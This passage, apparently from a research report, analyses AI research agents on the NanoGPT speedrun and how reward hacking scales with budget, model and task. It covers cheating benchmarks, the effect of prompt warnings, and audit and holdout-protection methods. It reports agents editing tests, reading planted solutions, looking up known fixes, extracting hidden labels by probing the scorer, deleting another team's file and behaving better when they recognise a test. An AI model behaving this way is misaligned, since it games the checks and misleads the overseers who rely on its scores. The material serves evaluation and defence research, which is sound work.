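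Going from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds takes almost 180 successive cuts of 1%. At METR's rate, that would be about 2,800 hours of work, or $440,000. METR estimated that people had spent only about 1,650 hours in total on the speedrun up to April 2026. A human cost based on many small improvements doesn't reflect an idea like this, and an average that included it might make human work look far cheaper. METR had warned that its method works best when progress is fairly smooth.

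### Why agents lead at first and then fall behind

Even if an agent beats people with a budget of $1,000, two such runs may not bring twice the gain. METR explains this by comparing research to picking apples. Agents quickly pick the apples on the low branches but can't reach the higher ones, while people are slower but can reach more of the tree. The first run empties the low branches, so a second can't repeat its gain.

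This explanation also predicts that earlier human work shouldn't change how agents compare with people, because people find improvements of all kinds. Later agents should do worse when other agents have already worked on the problem, because they look for the same kinds of improvement. METR did not test either prediction. The attempt to start from record 12 can't be used to test them, because the models remembered some of the answers.

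METR's runs fit the idea only loosely. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 leveled off almost immediately, but newer models kept improving as spending rose into the thousands of dollars, with roughly equal gains from each doubling of the budget. GPT-5.5's 650 variants were mostly combinations of the same few settings, which looks like an agent stuck on easy improvements. But a poor harness could also cause that, and another run of the same model might have tried something else. METR's published results are based on one run per model, and the error bands cover timing noise, not differences between runs.

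### Prime Intellect's longer runs

Prime Intellect gave agents more room to improve. Its 153 runs, published in August 2026, used the speedrun's optimizer track, which counts training steps instead of seconds. Contestants can change only the optimizer and related settings, such as the learning rate and the initial weights, not the model's architecture or data. Each run had eight H200 GPUs and no internet access. The agents started from a version that needed 3,290 steps and knew that a better one existed. Prime Intellect used 2,600 steps as the human record, though this figure came from a submission not yet accepted.

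Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps in 8.7 days, closing 81.7% of the gap between the starting point and the human record (564 of 690 steps).

Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* also gives most agents a result marked "@24H", which is the best validated record from the first 24 hours of agent time in the same long run. For Fable 5 it was 3,010 steps, or 41% of the gap. Fable 5 saved 280 steps in the first day and another 284 in the next 7.7 days. The last column of the table divides the later savings by the number of times the running time doubled after the first day.

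| Agent | Steps after 24 hours | Steps at the end | Agent time | Steps saved per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days | 91 |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days | 81 |
| Kimi K3, Prime Intellect's harness | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 days | 106 |
| Kimi K3, its own harness | 3,135 | 2,974 | 5.1 days | 69 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 days | 102 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days | 45 |
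| Muse Spark 1.1 | 3,240 | 3,232 | 3.7 days | 4 |

Extra time clearly helped most of these agents, but Muse Spark 1.1 shows that time alone isn't enough. It ran 489 experiments and improved by only eight steps after the first day. Opus 5 saved 370 steps in total with 292 experiments. The final results don't compare the models fairly, because the runs had such different lengths.

For most models, Prime Intellect also launched at least three runs, compared them after about a day and continued only the most promising. At that point, two runs of the same model and harness typically differed by about 54 steps. If that is the average difference and results are normally distributed, the best of three would be about 40 steps ahead of a typical run. Someone who paid for a single one-day run of Fable 5 might therefore expect about 3,050 steps instead of 3,010. The 8.7 days also exclude the abandoned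 runs. Two of a day each would bring the total to 10.7 days.

The same ideas turned up in almost every run, but the better agents gained more from them by measuring more carefully and returning to earlier results. They tested borderline changes on three seeds and used eight only when the evidence justified it. They also removed parts that no longer helped and retried ideas that had failed under an older version, which once saved Fable 5 another 31 steps. In 42 of about 100 runs, the agents discovered that the loss varies slightly when training is repeated with the same seed, but much less than it varies between seeds. Comparing two versions on one seed therefore let them detect smaller improvements for the same GPU time.

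### How far the two studies can be compared

Fable 5's 81.7% and Opus 4.8's 1.5% measure different things. METR's agents had to improve on a record that contestants had refined for almost two years, using ideas that the models had not seen. Prime Intellect's agents started well behind a known human result, and the methods that worked all resembled published ones, which the models may have learned about in training. Also, training in fewer steps doesn't necessarily take less time, because a better optimizer can make each step slower.

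Both studies tested Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 cut training time by 1.5% in METR's run and the number of steps by 8.3% in Prime Intellect's, which gives some idea of how much the task matters. In Prime Intellect's runs, GPT-5.5 was 54 steps behind Opus 4.8 after a day, no more than the usual difference between two runs of the same model, so neither study establishes that Opus 4.8 is better at this work.

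The budgets were probably similar. If Fable 5 kept its eight GPUs for all 8.7 days, it used about 1,670 GPU-hours. At the $3.49 per GPU-hour price of Athanor's GPUs, that would cost about $5,800, plus model calls. Fable 5 is also newer than any model METR tested and may have a longer horizon. Calculating that horizon would require knowing how much it costs humans to make progress on the optimizer track, which nobody has estimated.

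The two studies do agree on the kind of progress agents make. Prime Intellect saw no fundamentally new method in any of its 153 runs. It also cites NanoGPT-Bench, by the company Intology, in which agents given about 2.7 days on eight GPUs recovered less than 10% of the progress humans had made in five months.

An earlier experiment, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), shows more directly where the ideas came from. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 spent two weeks on the optimizer track with access to other contestants' submissions, and used about 14,000 GPU-hours on about 10,000 training runs. Opus 4.7 reached 2,930 steps, beating what was then the human record of 2,990, but its winning version relied heavily on methods that other contestants had published. In one stage, Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, and neither agent improved on the baseline.

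## Estimating how exploitation changes with budget, model and task

METR had to lock parts of the speedrun code because its agents tried to cheat. Many research tasks are harder to protect, and anyone who raises the budget on such a task needs to know how much of the extra score will come from exploits. The common worry that more compute makes exploits "more effective" can refer to the chance that a single attempt contains an exploit, the number of attempts, or the score that an exploit adds. A larger budget directly changes only the number of attempts.

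### How the three quantities combine

Suppose the agent improving the image classifier makes 100 attempts, each with a 0.5% chance of containing an exploit that adds five points to the visible score. If the agent keeps any exploit it finds, 39% of runs end with an inflated score, by the earlier formula for repeated attempts. Exploits add an average of 2.0 points across all runs. The table shows the effect of doubling one quantity.

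| Change | Attempts | Chance per attempt | Points an exploit adds | Runs with an exploit | Average inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.5% | 5 | 39% | 2.0 points |
| Twice the budget | 200 | 0.5% | 5 | 63% | 3.2 points |
| An agent more prone to cheat | 100 | 1% | 5 | 63% | 3.2 points |
| A more valuable exploit | 100 | 0.5% | 10 | 39% | 3.9 points |

Doubling the budget has the same effect as switching to an agent that is twice as likely to cheat on each attempt. So a rise in inflated scores after a budget increase doesn't mean the agent has become more inclined to cheat.

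With best-of-n sampling, a larger budget only adds attempts, but a research agent may also change its behavior during a longer run. It has more time to look through files, and it may run out of legitimate ideas. It can also build exploits that take too many steps for a short run. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, several attempted exploits took 30 to 40 steps or more.

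Most published exploit rates count whole runs, so they depend on both the chance of an exploit per attempt and the number of attempts. If 30% of runs contain an exploit and each run makes 50 independent attempts, the chance per attempt is about 0.7%. With twice as many attempts, 51% of runs would contain an exploit, so a rate measured on short runs can't be applied directly to longer runs. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, asks researchers to state what they counted, how many independent runs they made and whether the behavior persists once the loophole is closed.

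### Frequent exploits that add little

In Jain's audit for Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, Opus 4.8 looked up the known fix in 63% of its successful runs on SWE-bench Pro, or about 55% of all tasks. Sealing the environment lowered its score by only 14.1 points, so it would probably have solved roughly three quarters of those tasks without looking up the fix.

This estimate is rough, because the sealed harness also blocks honest uses of the internet and scores vary between runs. But it shows that the 63% would be a misleading measure of inflation. Jain also tested Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, which lost 20.7 points when the environment was sealed. It may have cheated more often than Opus 4.8 or been less able to solve the tasks without the answers, but no retrieval rate is available to tell which.

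Exploits can also account for the entire gain. On the BAITBENCH task where every label is a coin flip, the typical run that the judges classed as reward hacking scored 25 percentage points higher on the public test than on the hidden one. The typical gap in the other runs was half a point. The judges had seen the hidden scores, so their verdicts could be expected to match the gaps, but the size of the gaps shows that an agent with the answers to a test can gain far more than it could by tuning a model legitimately.

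### One model, very different rates

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests of ordinary coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. An agent can then pass only by cheating, for example by editing the tests or writing code that recognizes them. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of one set of tasks built from repairs to real software and on 2.9% of a set built from short programming problems. The agent also had more tools on the repair tasks, so the kind of task may not explain the whole difference.

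The ranking of models can also change from test to test. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) planted a folder with the solution and the grader's tests in each of 89 command-line tasks, and used file monitors to record whether an agent opened them. It also ran four of its five models on two older benchmarks, ImpossibleBench and EvilGenie. All four cheated on 78–100% of tasks in ImpossibleBench, but none cheated on more than 2% in EvilGenie. GLM-5.2 cheated the most of the four on the planted-folder tasks and the least on ImpossibleBench. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), an earlier benchmark built on the same principle, planted four kinds of flaw in 21 games and likewise found that a model's behavior in one setting did not predict its behavior in another.

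BAITBENCH placed its shortcuts in the data. In one task, the same people or devices appeared in both the training set and the public test, so an agent could look up a target instead of predicting it. The judges classed 82.5% of runs on that task as reward hacking, compared with 16.3% on the coin-flip task. The overall rate fell from 70.7% with 100 rows of data to 47.9% with 100,000, though it didn't fall on the task with repeated people and devices. Prasad and colleagues think the overall rate fell because more data makes an honest model easier to fit. If they are right, extra compute might also reduce cheating where it makes honest progress easier.

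A low exploitation rate can mean that an agent gave up early and had little opportunity to cheat. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest rate in BAITBENCH, at 20.8%, but more than half of its runs recorded no experiment. Among the runs in which it did some work, the rate was 46.8%. A larger budget that kept such an agent working might therefore raise its rate without making it more inclined to cheat.

A model's training also seems to affect how often it exploits tasks. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a comparison of two related DeepSeek models on the same tool-use tasks. The exploit rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version with additional reinforcement learning. The comparison covers training methods in a single model family and did not test the effect of giving one finished model more time.

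Exploits tend to be more common on harder tasks. Roth and colleagues sorted their tasks by how long models took to solve them honestly, and found more cheating on the slower ones. In SpecBench, the gap between visible and hidden test scores widened with the size of the program the agent had to write. Among the worst tenth of runs, it grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. Large tasks take longer, so neither result can separate the effect of difficulty from that of time. The SpecBench gap also includes honest failures to make features work together. Zhao and colleagues also found smaller gaps for stronger models, although none closed the gap.

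### What a warning changes

In 2025, METR reported that o3, an OpenAI model, exploited one RE-Bench task in almost every run. The agent had to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model without changing the resulting weights much. An obvious exploit is to copy the reference weights and skip the training. METR tried several changes to the prompt, but none reduced the exploitation much.

A small replication repeated this task ten times with o3, and an AI judge marked all ten runs as exploits. Telling the model not to copy the reference weights made no difference, but threatening disqualification for cheating reduced the exploits to 3 of 10 runs. If the warning had no effect, a difference this large would occur less than 1% of the time. But the warning was one of several prompts in the replication, and 3 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. A different version,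 written as a casual request from a colleague, led to exploits again.

Roth and colleagues tested warnings on a larger scale, running five models on all 89 tasks with five different prompts. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent opened the planted files.

| Model | No warning | Avoid unintended solutions | Possible information leak | Do not open solutions or tests | Do not read this folder |
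|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

The second column, the general warning, matters most in practice, because a buyer who knew about a particular flaw could fix it. For four of the models, this warning cut the average rate from 33% to 18%, so a buyer could do about twice as many independent runs at the same risk of at least one exploit. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was 12 points higher with the warning, but with fewer than 90 runs, that difference could be chance.

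These rates count access to the files, whether or not the agent benefited. They also exclude any exploit that Roth and colleagues did not plant. Without a warning, some agents may not have realized that the files were off limits. In one such run, Opus 5 reported that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the work without it. Even a specific prohibition can leave loopholes. GLM-5.2 reasoned that the ban on reading the folder might still allow it to run the scripts inside.

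Warnings reduced exploitation much less in BAITBENCH. A rule against leaked and duplicated data lowered the average exploitation rate from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of that drop came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell by 24.4 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 8.3. Six of the seven agents each showed awareness of the problem in at least 88% of their runs that both judges classed as reward hacking. The basic instructions told every agent to keep experimenting until someone stopped it, which may have weakened the warning's effect.

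The largest effects in ImpossibleBench came from telling agents what to do instead of cheating. On the altered programming problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loose prompt, but only 1% of the time with a stricter prompt that told it to stop and report any flawed tests. On the software repairs, a similar change lowered the rate only from 66% to 54%. When the agent could also end the run by asking for human help, GPT-5's rate dropped to 9%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Many research harnesses instead push the agent to continue, even if it has found no honest way to improve the score.

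### Agents that cheat less than their predecessors

A larger search over agent designs doesn't necessarily favor cheating. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, each agent tried to speed up small GPU programs, which were timed in isolation. The researchers then inserted the programs into three real training loops to see how much of the speedup remained. The original agent reward-hacked in 55% of 38 cases, an intermediate descendant in 39% and the final one in 32%. A production agent that people had developed over two years also reward-hacked in 39%.

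The fall from 55% to 32% is a difference of nine cases, which would be barely significant if the cases were independent. One possible reason for the fall is that the selection process used hidden scores, so an agent gained nothing by inflating the score it could see. Every code-writing prompt in the final agent also states that the real test uses data the model can't see. The agent has a rule against picking lucky high scores too, but the rule never changed the agent's choice when the researchers replayed it on later runs. Every agent had a fixed budget, so the experiment suggests that better harnesses can reduce cheating but doesn't show whether longer runs would.

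Some of the newest models also cheat far less in tests. News reports of this in December 2026 are based on Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary agent tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. The test counts both tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary to reach a goal as cheating. In one example, an agent freed up storage by deleting a file that another team was using.

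| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for Fable, Opus and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), which also reports that open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. The decline therefore does not hold for all models. Even at a rate of 0.8%, the chance of at least one exploit in 100 independent runs is 55%.

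These low rates may not carry over to other tasks. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports average cheating rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5 on a different set of planted traps, compared with 4.1% for both models in Gray Swan's test. In one environment where Fable 5.2 often cheated, adding a line that described the task as a benchmark of agent behavior lowered its rate from 34% to 7%. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. These results are tentative and come from one environment, chosen because the model cheated there. But they raise the possibility that a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, in which case published rates would understate cheating in ordinary work.

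Newer models can also exploit a flaw more than older ones. In Jain's tests, Opus 4.8 did so more than Opus 4.6. A buyer can't infer a model's exploit rate from its release date or general ability.

### Experiments that vary the budget

There is very little direct evidence on whether larger budgets increase exploitation. No published study appears to have run research agents at several assigned budgets, with enough repeats, and reported the exploit rate at each. Cost is one obstacle. Detecting a rise in the exploit rate from 20% to 30% would take about 290 runs at each of two budgets. At $500 and $1,000 per run, the allowances in RSIGym, that could cost up to $435,000.

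Jain's results come closest to showing how exploitation changes with budget, because they cover several effort settings for the same model. The table shows how many points each model lost on SWE-bench Multilingual when the environment was sealed.

| Effort setting | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5.2 | 3.3 | – |
| Medium | 4.0 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| High | 3.8 | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| Extra high | 8.2 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
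| Maximum | 9.1 | 4.3 | – |

The losses are generally larger at the top settings, but they don't grow at every step. Opus 4.8 lost less at high effort than at low effort, and Opus 4.7 lost less at maximum than at extra high. A percentage point is only three of the benchmark's 300 tasks, so several of these differences could be noise. The increase in Opus 4.8's loss between high and extra high is less likely to be noise. It could mean that the model looked up more fixes, or that it looked them up on tasks it would otherwise have failed. Jain's audit of individual runs can't show which, because it covered only the maximum setting of Opus 4.8.

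Zhong and colleagues allowed models up to ten scored submissions instead of one, with feedback after each failure. The average cheating rate on the altered repair tasks rose from 33% to 38%, and the pass rate on the original tasks rose from 80% to 83%. If each submission had been an independent chance to cheat, the cheating rate would have risen to 98%. The small increase suggests that a model tends either to cheat on a task almost at once or not to cheat on it at all. The models date from 2025 and could read the tests even with a single submission, so an agent that discovers flaws gradually might behave differently.

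Prasad and colleagues ran a few pilots with different time limits before building BAITBENCH. Agents had to improve a small language model at writing code, and the prompt did not forbid training on the test. Agents cheated in two of the three runs with a two-hour limit and in both runs with a four-hour limit. The cheating runs scored 86.0% and 99.4% with the two-hour limit, and 70.1% and 75.6% with the four-hour limit, so there was no sign that extra time made the exploits more effective. Five runs are too few to estimate how the exploit rate changes with time. With explicit rules against cheating, an agent took ten hours to reach 53% with the same small model. In a separate pilot with Karpathy's autoresearch, they gave agents less compute per experiment and impossible targets, and saw no clear cheating.

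The timing of exploits within a run gives some indirect but mixed evidence. In the planted-folder tasks with a general warning, half of the agents' first exploits came in the first quarter of the run. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that exploits under ordinary instructions tended to appear late in a run. An agent can find an open folder as soon as it looks around, so extending the run would add few exploits of that kind. If the flaw takes longer to find, a short limit on the run might prevent some exploits, but an agent that knows about the limit might start looking sooner.

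A tight budget might even favor exploits. In *SWE-Marathon*, exploit attempts used only 5–45% as many tokens as honest runs on the same task. If an honest solution takes 10 million tokens and an exploit takes 2 million, an agent with 5 million can succeed only by cheating. A larger budget would make honest success possible. But none of these exploits earned any credit, so they may have used fewer tokens partly because they were incomplete.

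An agent could also exploit the budget itself by using computation that isn't counted against it. Meng and colleagues designed RSIGym to check each request against the run's remaining allowance and to keep its own record of costs. An agent that got around such controls might still produce a real improvement that held up on hidden tests, but the recorded cost would be too low, so a returns curve would make a small budget look more productive than it was.

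## Separating real improvement from noise and exploitation

An exploit rate describes many runs, but a buyer usually has one result and wants to know how much of the improvement is real. To find out, the buyer has to audit the result with a series of checks, each of which rules out a different false explanation for the higher score.

Suppose the image-classifier agent has used its four GPU-days and reports that accuracy on the 200 visible photographs rose from 80% to 90%. Its final program differs from the original in five ways, and each training run still takes half an hour. The company can check the result in eight steps.

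| Step | What it catches | What it misses | Cost here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Freeze the code, the model and the claim | Later edits, or a switch to another candidate after a bad result | Anything already wrong | Minutes |
| 2. Rerun from clean code on another machine | Leftover files, stored results, an altered grader | Exploits inside the submitted code | 0.5 GPU-hours |
| 3. Train the old and new versions with fresh seeds | Lucky training runs | Anything repeatable, including exploits | 8 GPU-hours |
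| 4. Score both on hidden data | Leaked answers, changes that suit only the visible test | Flaws that the hidden data shares, such as a watermark on every dog | Minutes, plus the labeling |
| 5. Test on another dataset or scale | Gains that depend on one dataset or model size | Shortcuts that also work there | 8 GPU-hours, plus new data |
| 6. Remove each change in turn | Changes that contribute nothing | Changes that duplicate each other | 20 GPU-hours |
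| 7. Read the trajectory | Forbidden methods that the scores don't reveal | Actions that left no record | Model tokens and some hours of a person's time |
| 8. Ask an expert whether the change is usable | Brittle or impractical changes | Good ideas that the expert finds strange | A few hours |

The full audit uses 36.5 GPU-hours, or 38% of the 96 that the search used. If the whole gain disappears at step 3, the audit ends after only 8.5 GPU-hours.

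### From ten points to four

At step 3, the company trains each version eight times. On the visible photographs, the old version averages 80% and the new one 87%. The other three points the agent reported were selection noise, because it had submitted a lucky training run.

On the hidden photographs, the old version still scores 80% but the new one scores 85%. The new version's gap between visible and hidden accuracy means that either some test answers leaked to the agent, or it picked changes that happened to suit the 200 visible photographs. The company compares the files and finds 27 of the visible photographs in the agent's training data. A classifier with 85% accuracy would normally get about 23 of them right. This one has memorized all 27, and the four extra correct answers out of 200 raise its visible accuracy by two points. When the company deletes the leaked photographs and retrains,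 visible accuracy falls to 85%, so the leak explains the whole gap.

The company then trains and tests both versions on photographs from a different source. The old version scores 70% and the new one 74%, so one of the remaining five points seems to depend on the original dataset. The company should expect a gain of about five points if it keeps classifying the same kind of photograph, and about four if its photographs will come from new sources.

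That last percentage point is the least certain. With 2,000 new photographs, the gain of four has a standard error of up to about 1.4 points, so the real gain there could easily be five. A one-point gain also removes a different share of the classifier's mistakes on each dataset. Going from 80% to 85% removes a quarter of them, while going from 70% to 74% removes only 13%.

The order of the steps affects what the company learns. If it had started with the new dataset, it would have seen the gain fall from ten points to four without knowing whether the cause was luck, a leak or a narrow method. Looking for the leak before repeating the runs would have been worse. A single retraining without the leaked photographs would have scored about 85%, and the company would have compared that with the agent's lucky 90% and attributed five points to the leak, which accounted for only two.

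### Freezing the claim and repeating the runs

Freezing should cover the agent's description of its method as well as the code. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents at Anthropic train small models to behave more safely. Before each training run, the agent wrote a short paper describing the method, and the system froze the text before anyone saw a result. A monitoring model compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if they differed in any important way. The agent therefore could not invent a new explanation for whatever happened to work.

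Most of a reported gain can disappear when the tests are repeated. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) examined 16 runs of GEPA and a similar program, SkillOpt-Lite, on command-line tasks. Each program tried every candidate once per task during the search. Eight new attempts per task showed that most of the recorded gain was noise, and that the individual choices between candidates had been little better than chance.

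When a new version is rerun on fresh seeds, the old version needs to be rerun on the same seeds. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) tested six reward functions for training game-playing and similar agents by reinforcement learning, three of them finalists from an evolutionary search and three from a random search. On fresh seeds, all three from the evolutionary search scored lower than before, and all three from the random search scored higher. Selection noise explains the lower scores but not the higher ones. The two groups used different fresh seeds, so one set may have been harder.

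The agent can run a check that takes less compute during the search. In *AutoScientists* (2026), an apparent gain within the normal range of noise had to hold up on a second seed before other agents could build on it. This stops many false improvements, but a change that has no effect can still beat an accurately measured record on both seeds about one time in four.

Auditors should fix the number of runs beforehand and count them all, because repetition can itself become an exploit. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts to find a method. In 26 of those, the agent had rerun the same model in the hope of a higher score. One lucky rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard, which no other kind of cheating did.

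### How repeated queries wear out a hidden test

A hidden test stays reliable over a very large number of questions if nobody uses its answers to choose later questions. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) compares questions fixed in advance with adaptive ones, which depend on earlier answers. To answer m fixed questions with an error of at most τ, a test needs a number of examples proportional to log(m)/τ². If the questions are adaptive and the test returns unmodified scores, the number of examples may have to grow in proportion to m.

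Suppose a hidden test has 4,000 yes-or-no labels that are all coin flips, so no honest method can beat 50% except by luck. An agent submits 1,000 random sets of answers, and the luckiest scores about 52.6%. The agent then takes the roughly 500 sets that scored above 50% and submits their majority answer for each item. This submission will score about 61%, though it would still get 50% on new data. Each of the better sets agrees with the true labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages.

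Blum and Hardt (2015) describe a boosting attack in *The Ladder*. They proved that after k submissions to an ordinary leaderboard with n labels, the attack's false gain can grow in proportion to √(k/n).

Overfitting of this kind doesn't require intent to cheat. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulated an analyst who had 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 candidate variables, all random. The analyst kept the variables that seemed to predict the label in both sets, which looks like a sensible precaution, and combined the best 500. The resulting classifier scored above 63% on both sets, although its true accuracy was 50%. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) found that search programs driven by language models also overfit their code to a reused benchmark without prompts that encourage it.

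The remedy is to return less information. Thresholdout, a method by Dwork and colleagues, compares a candidate's training score with its hidden score. If the two roughly agree, the analyst learns only that they agree. If they don't, the analyst receives the hidden score with random noise added, which uses up one unit of a fixed budget. In the simulation, the method prevented the false gain.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler. It shows a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old best. With k submissions and n test items, its largest possible error grows in proportion to (log(k)/n)^(1/3). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 increases that error by about a quarter, while the error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow tenfold. One version sets the margin automatically, based on how much the new submission and the previous best differ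 across the test items.

The margin also blocks a direct way of stealing labels. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave research agents unlimited access to a scoring program. The agents found the correct label for a test item by changing their answer to that item alone and checking whether the score went up. On a test set of 10,000 photographs, changing one answer moves the score by 0.01 percentage points, far less than any sensible margin, so the Ladder would not reveal the label.

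Parallel agents weaken this protection if each has its own leaderboard. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the Ladder then needs a test set that grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Eight agents that share what they learn would need about eight times as many test photographs for the same guarantee. Putting all eight on one leaderboard avoids this increase.

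### A practical limit on feedback

The company can work out how much feedback its hidden test can afford by counting the submissions that an agent could possibly make. If n is the number of test items and N the number of possible submissions, then with 95% probability every hidden score is within

ε = √(ln(40N) / (2n))

of the true accuracy. A yes-or-no answer gives the agent two ways to continue. Ten submissions that each receive such an answer can therefore take at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 different forms. An exact score on 10,000 photographs can take 10,001 values, so N grows much faster.

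| Feedback from 10,000 hidden photographs | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| One final score | 1.4 points |
| 1,000 submissions fixed in advance | 2.3 points |
| 10 submissions, yes-or-no answers | 2.3 points |
| 50 submissions, yes-or-no answers, ending at the fifth yes | 3.0 points |
| 50 submissions, yes-or-no answers | 4.4 points |
| 10 submissions, exact scores | 6.6 points |

Giving an agent ten exact scores can damage an evaluation more than giving it 50 yes-or-no answers. The fifth yes is a good point to stop because the agent learns little from a long series of noes. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* uses a similar count in its method, which shows the agent only whether a change was accepted and divides the allowed error among all possible histories of decisions.

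These margins are for the worst case, and ordinary use does much less harm. When Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions to a real Kaggle competition, the public scores differed from the private ones by no more than chance would explain. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who only check whether their latest entry beats their best one are in effect already using the Ladder. The hidden evaluation in Meta's AIRA2 experiments also showed little overfitting over 72 hours.

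A cap on the number of submissions may not be enough to stop agents that look for exploits. Wen and colleagues found that a cap suppressed cheating only when it was extremely tight, around ten submissions in hundreds of hours of research. With looser caps, the agents rationed their submissions and cheated in the same ways.

The company could therefore split its hidden photographs in half, using one half to give the agent yes-or-no answers during the search and saving the other for the audit. Using only half for the audit raises the margin of error for a single score from 1.4 points to 1.9. If the company then tells the agent its audit score and lets it continue, the next audit needs new photographs.

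### AutoResearchExam's test of generalization

Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, published in September 2026, tracks visible and hidden scores throughout each run. It gives agents 24 hours on each of 29 machine-learning tasks and lets them submit as often as they like. The agent sees a validation score after each submission. Whenever that score sets a new record, the benchmark also scores that submission on hidden data, without ever showing the agent the result.

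The main measure is the average hidden score over time:

AUARC = Σ rᵢ · Δtᵢ / T,

where rᵢ is the hidden score of the version in the lead, Δtᵢ is how long it stays there and T is the length of the run. An agent that holds 0.4 for six hours and 0.6 for the other 18 gets 0.55. The measure rewards early progress, so two agents with the same AUARC can finish with different results.

To see how well the gains generalize, Bespoke Labs calculates the same average for the validation scores and compares it with the hidden-test average. If validation averages 0.60 and the hidden test 0.54, the hidden-test average is 10% lower. That gap doesn't prove overfitting, because the hidden data may be harder. Scoring the starting program on both sets would help distinguish the two explanations, since nobody has tuned it to either set.

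Average hidden scores kept rising through the 24 hours, so these agents used the extra time for real improvements. Runs still had setbacks, as when Claude Fable 5.1 set a new validation record in one task with a version that did worse on the hidden test. Models that submitted more often did not get better hidden results. The correlation was −0.26, which is weak evidence with so few models, but it does not support the idea that more attempts are enough.

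Bespoke Labs also condensed what agents had learned into a one-sentence hint and gave it to a new, shorter run. On 22 tasks, the hint raised Claude Opus 5's hidden score from 0.44 to 0.55, closing about 70% of the gap to the full research run. A lucky seed or a tampered file in the earlier run could not have produced this gain. The hint may still describe a quirk of the task, which only a test on a new dataset would reveal.

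### Whether gains hold on new data and larger models

Two experiments at Anthropic tested this directly. In the first, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. A method's score was the share of the performance gap it closed, where 0 meant no better than the weak model and 1 meant as good as training on correct labels. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 after a week. The agents reached 0.97 on a set of chat data in five days, for about $18,000.

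In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers tested the two best methods on other data. The best closed 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human result. The second-best closed 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise. They tested only one method there, with simple scoring, so a better version might have worked.

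In the same experiment, a transfer test failed to catch an exploit. On the mathematics data, agents noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct and ignored the weak model. The researchers had set aside a second test with questions from other competitions, but the shortcut worked there too. A new dataset exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on it, so the company should choose one that lacks the pattern it suspects the agent has exploited.

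The second experiment, by Chen and colleagues, had better results. Teams of five agents tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior, such as deception, in models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen, in almost all of the simulated conversations that tested for the same misbehavior, and on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

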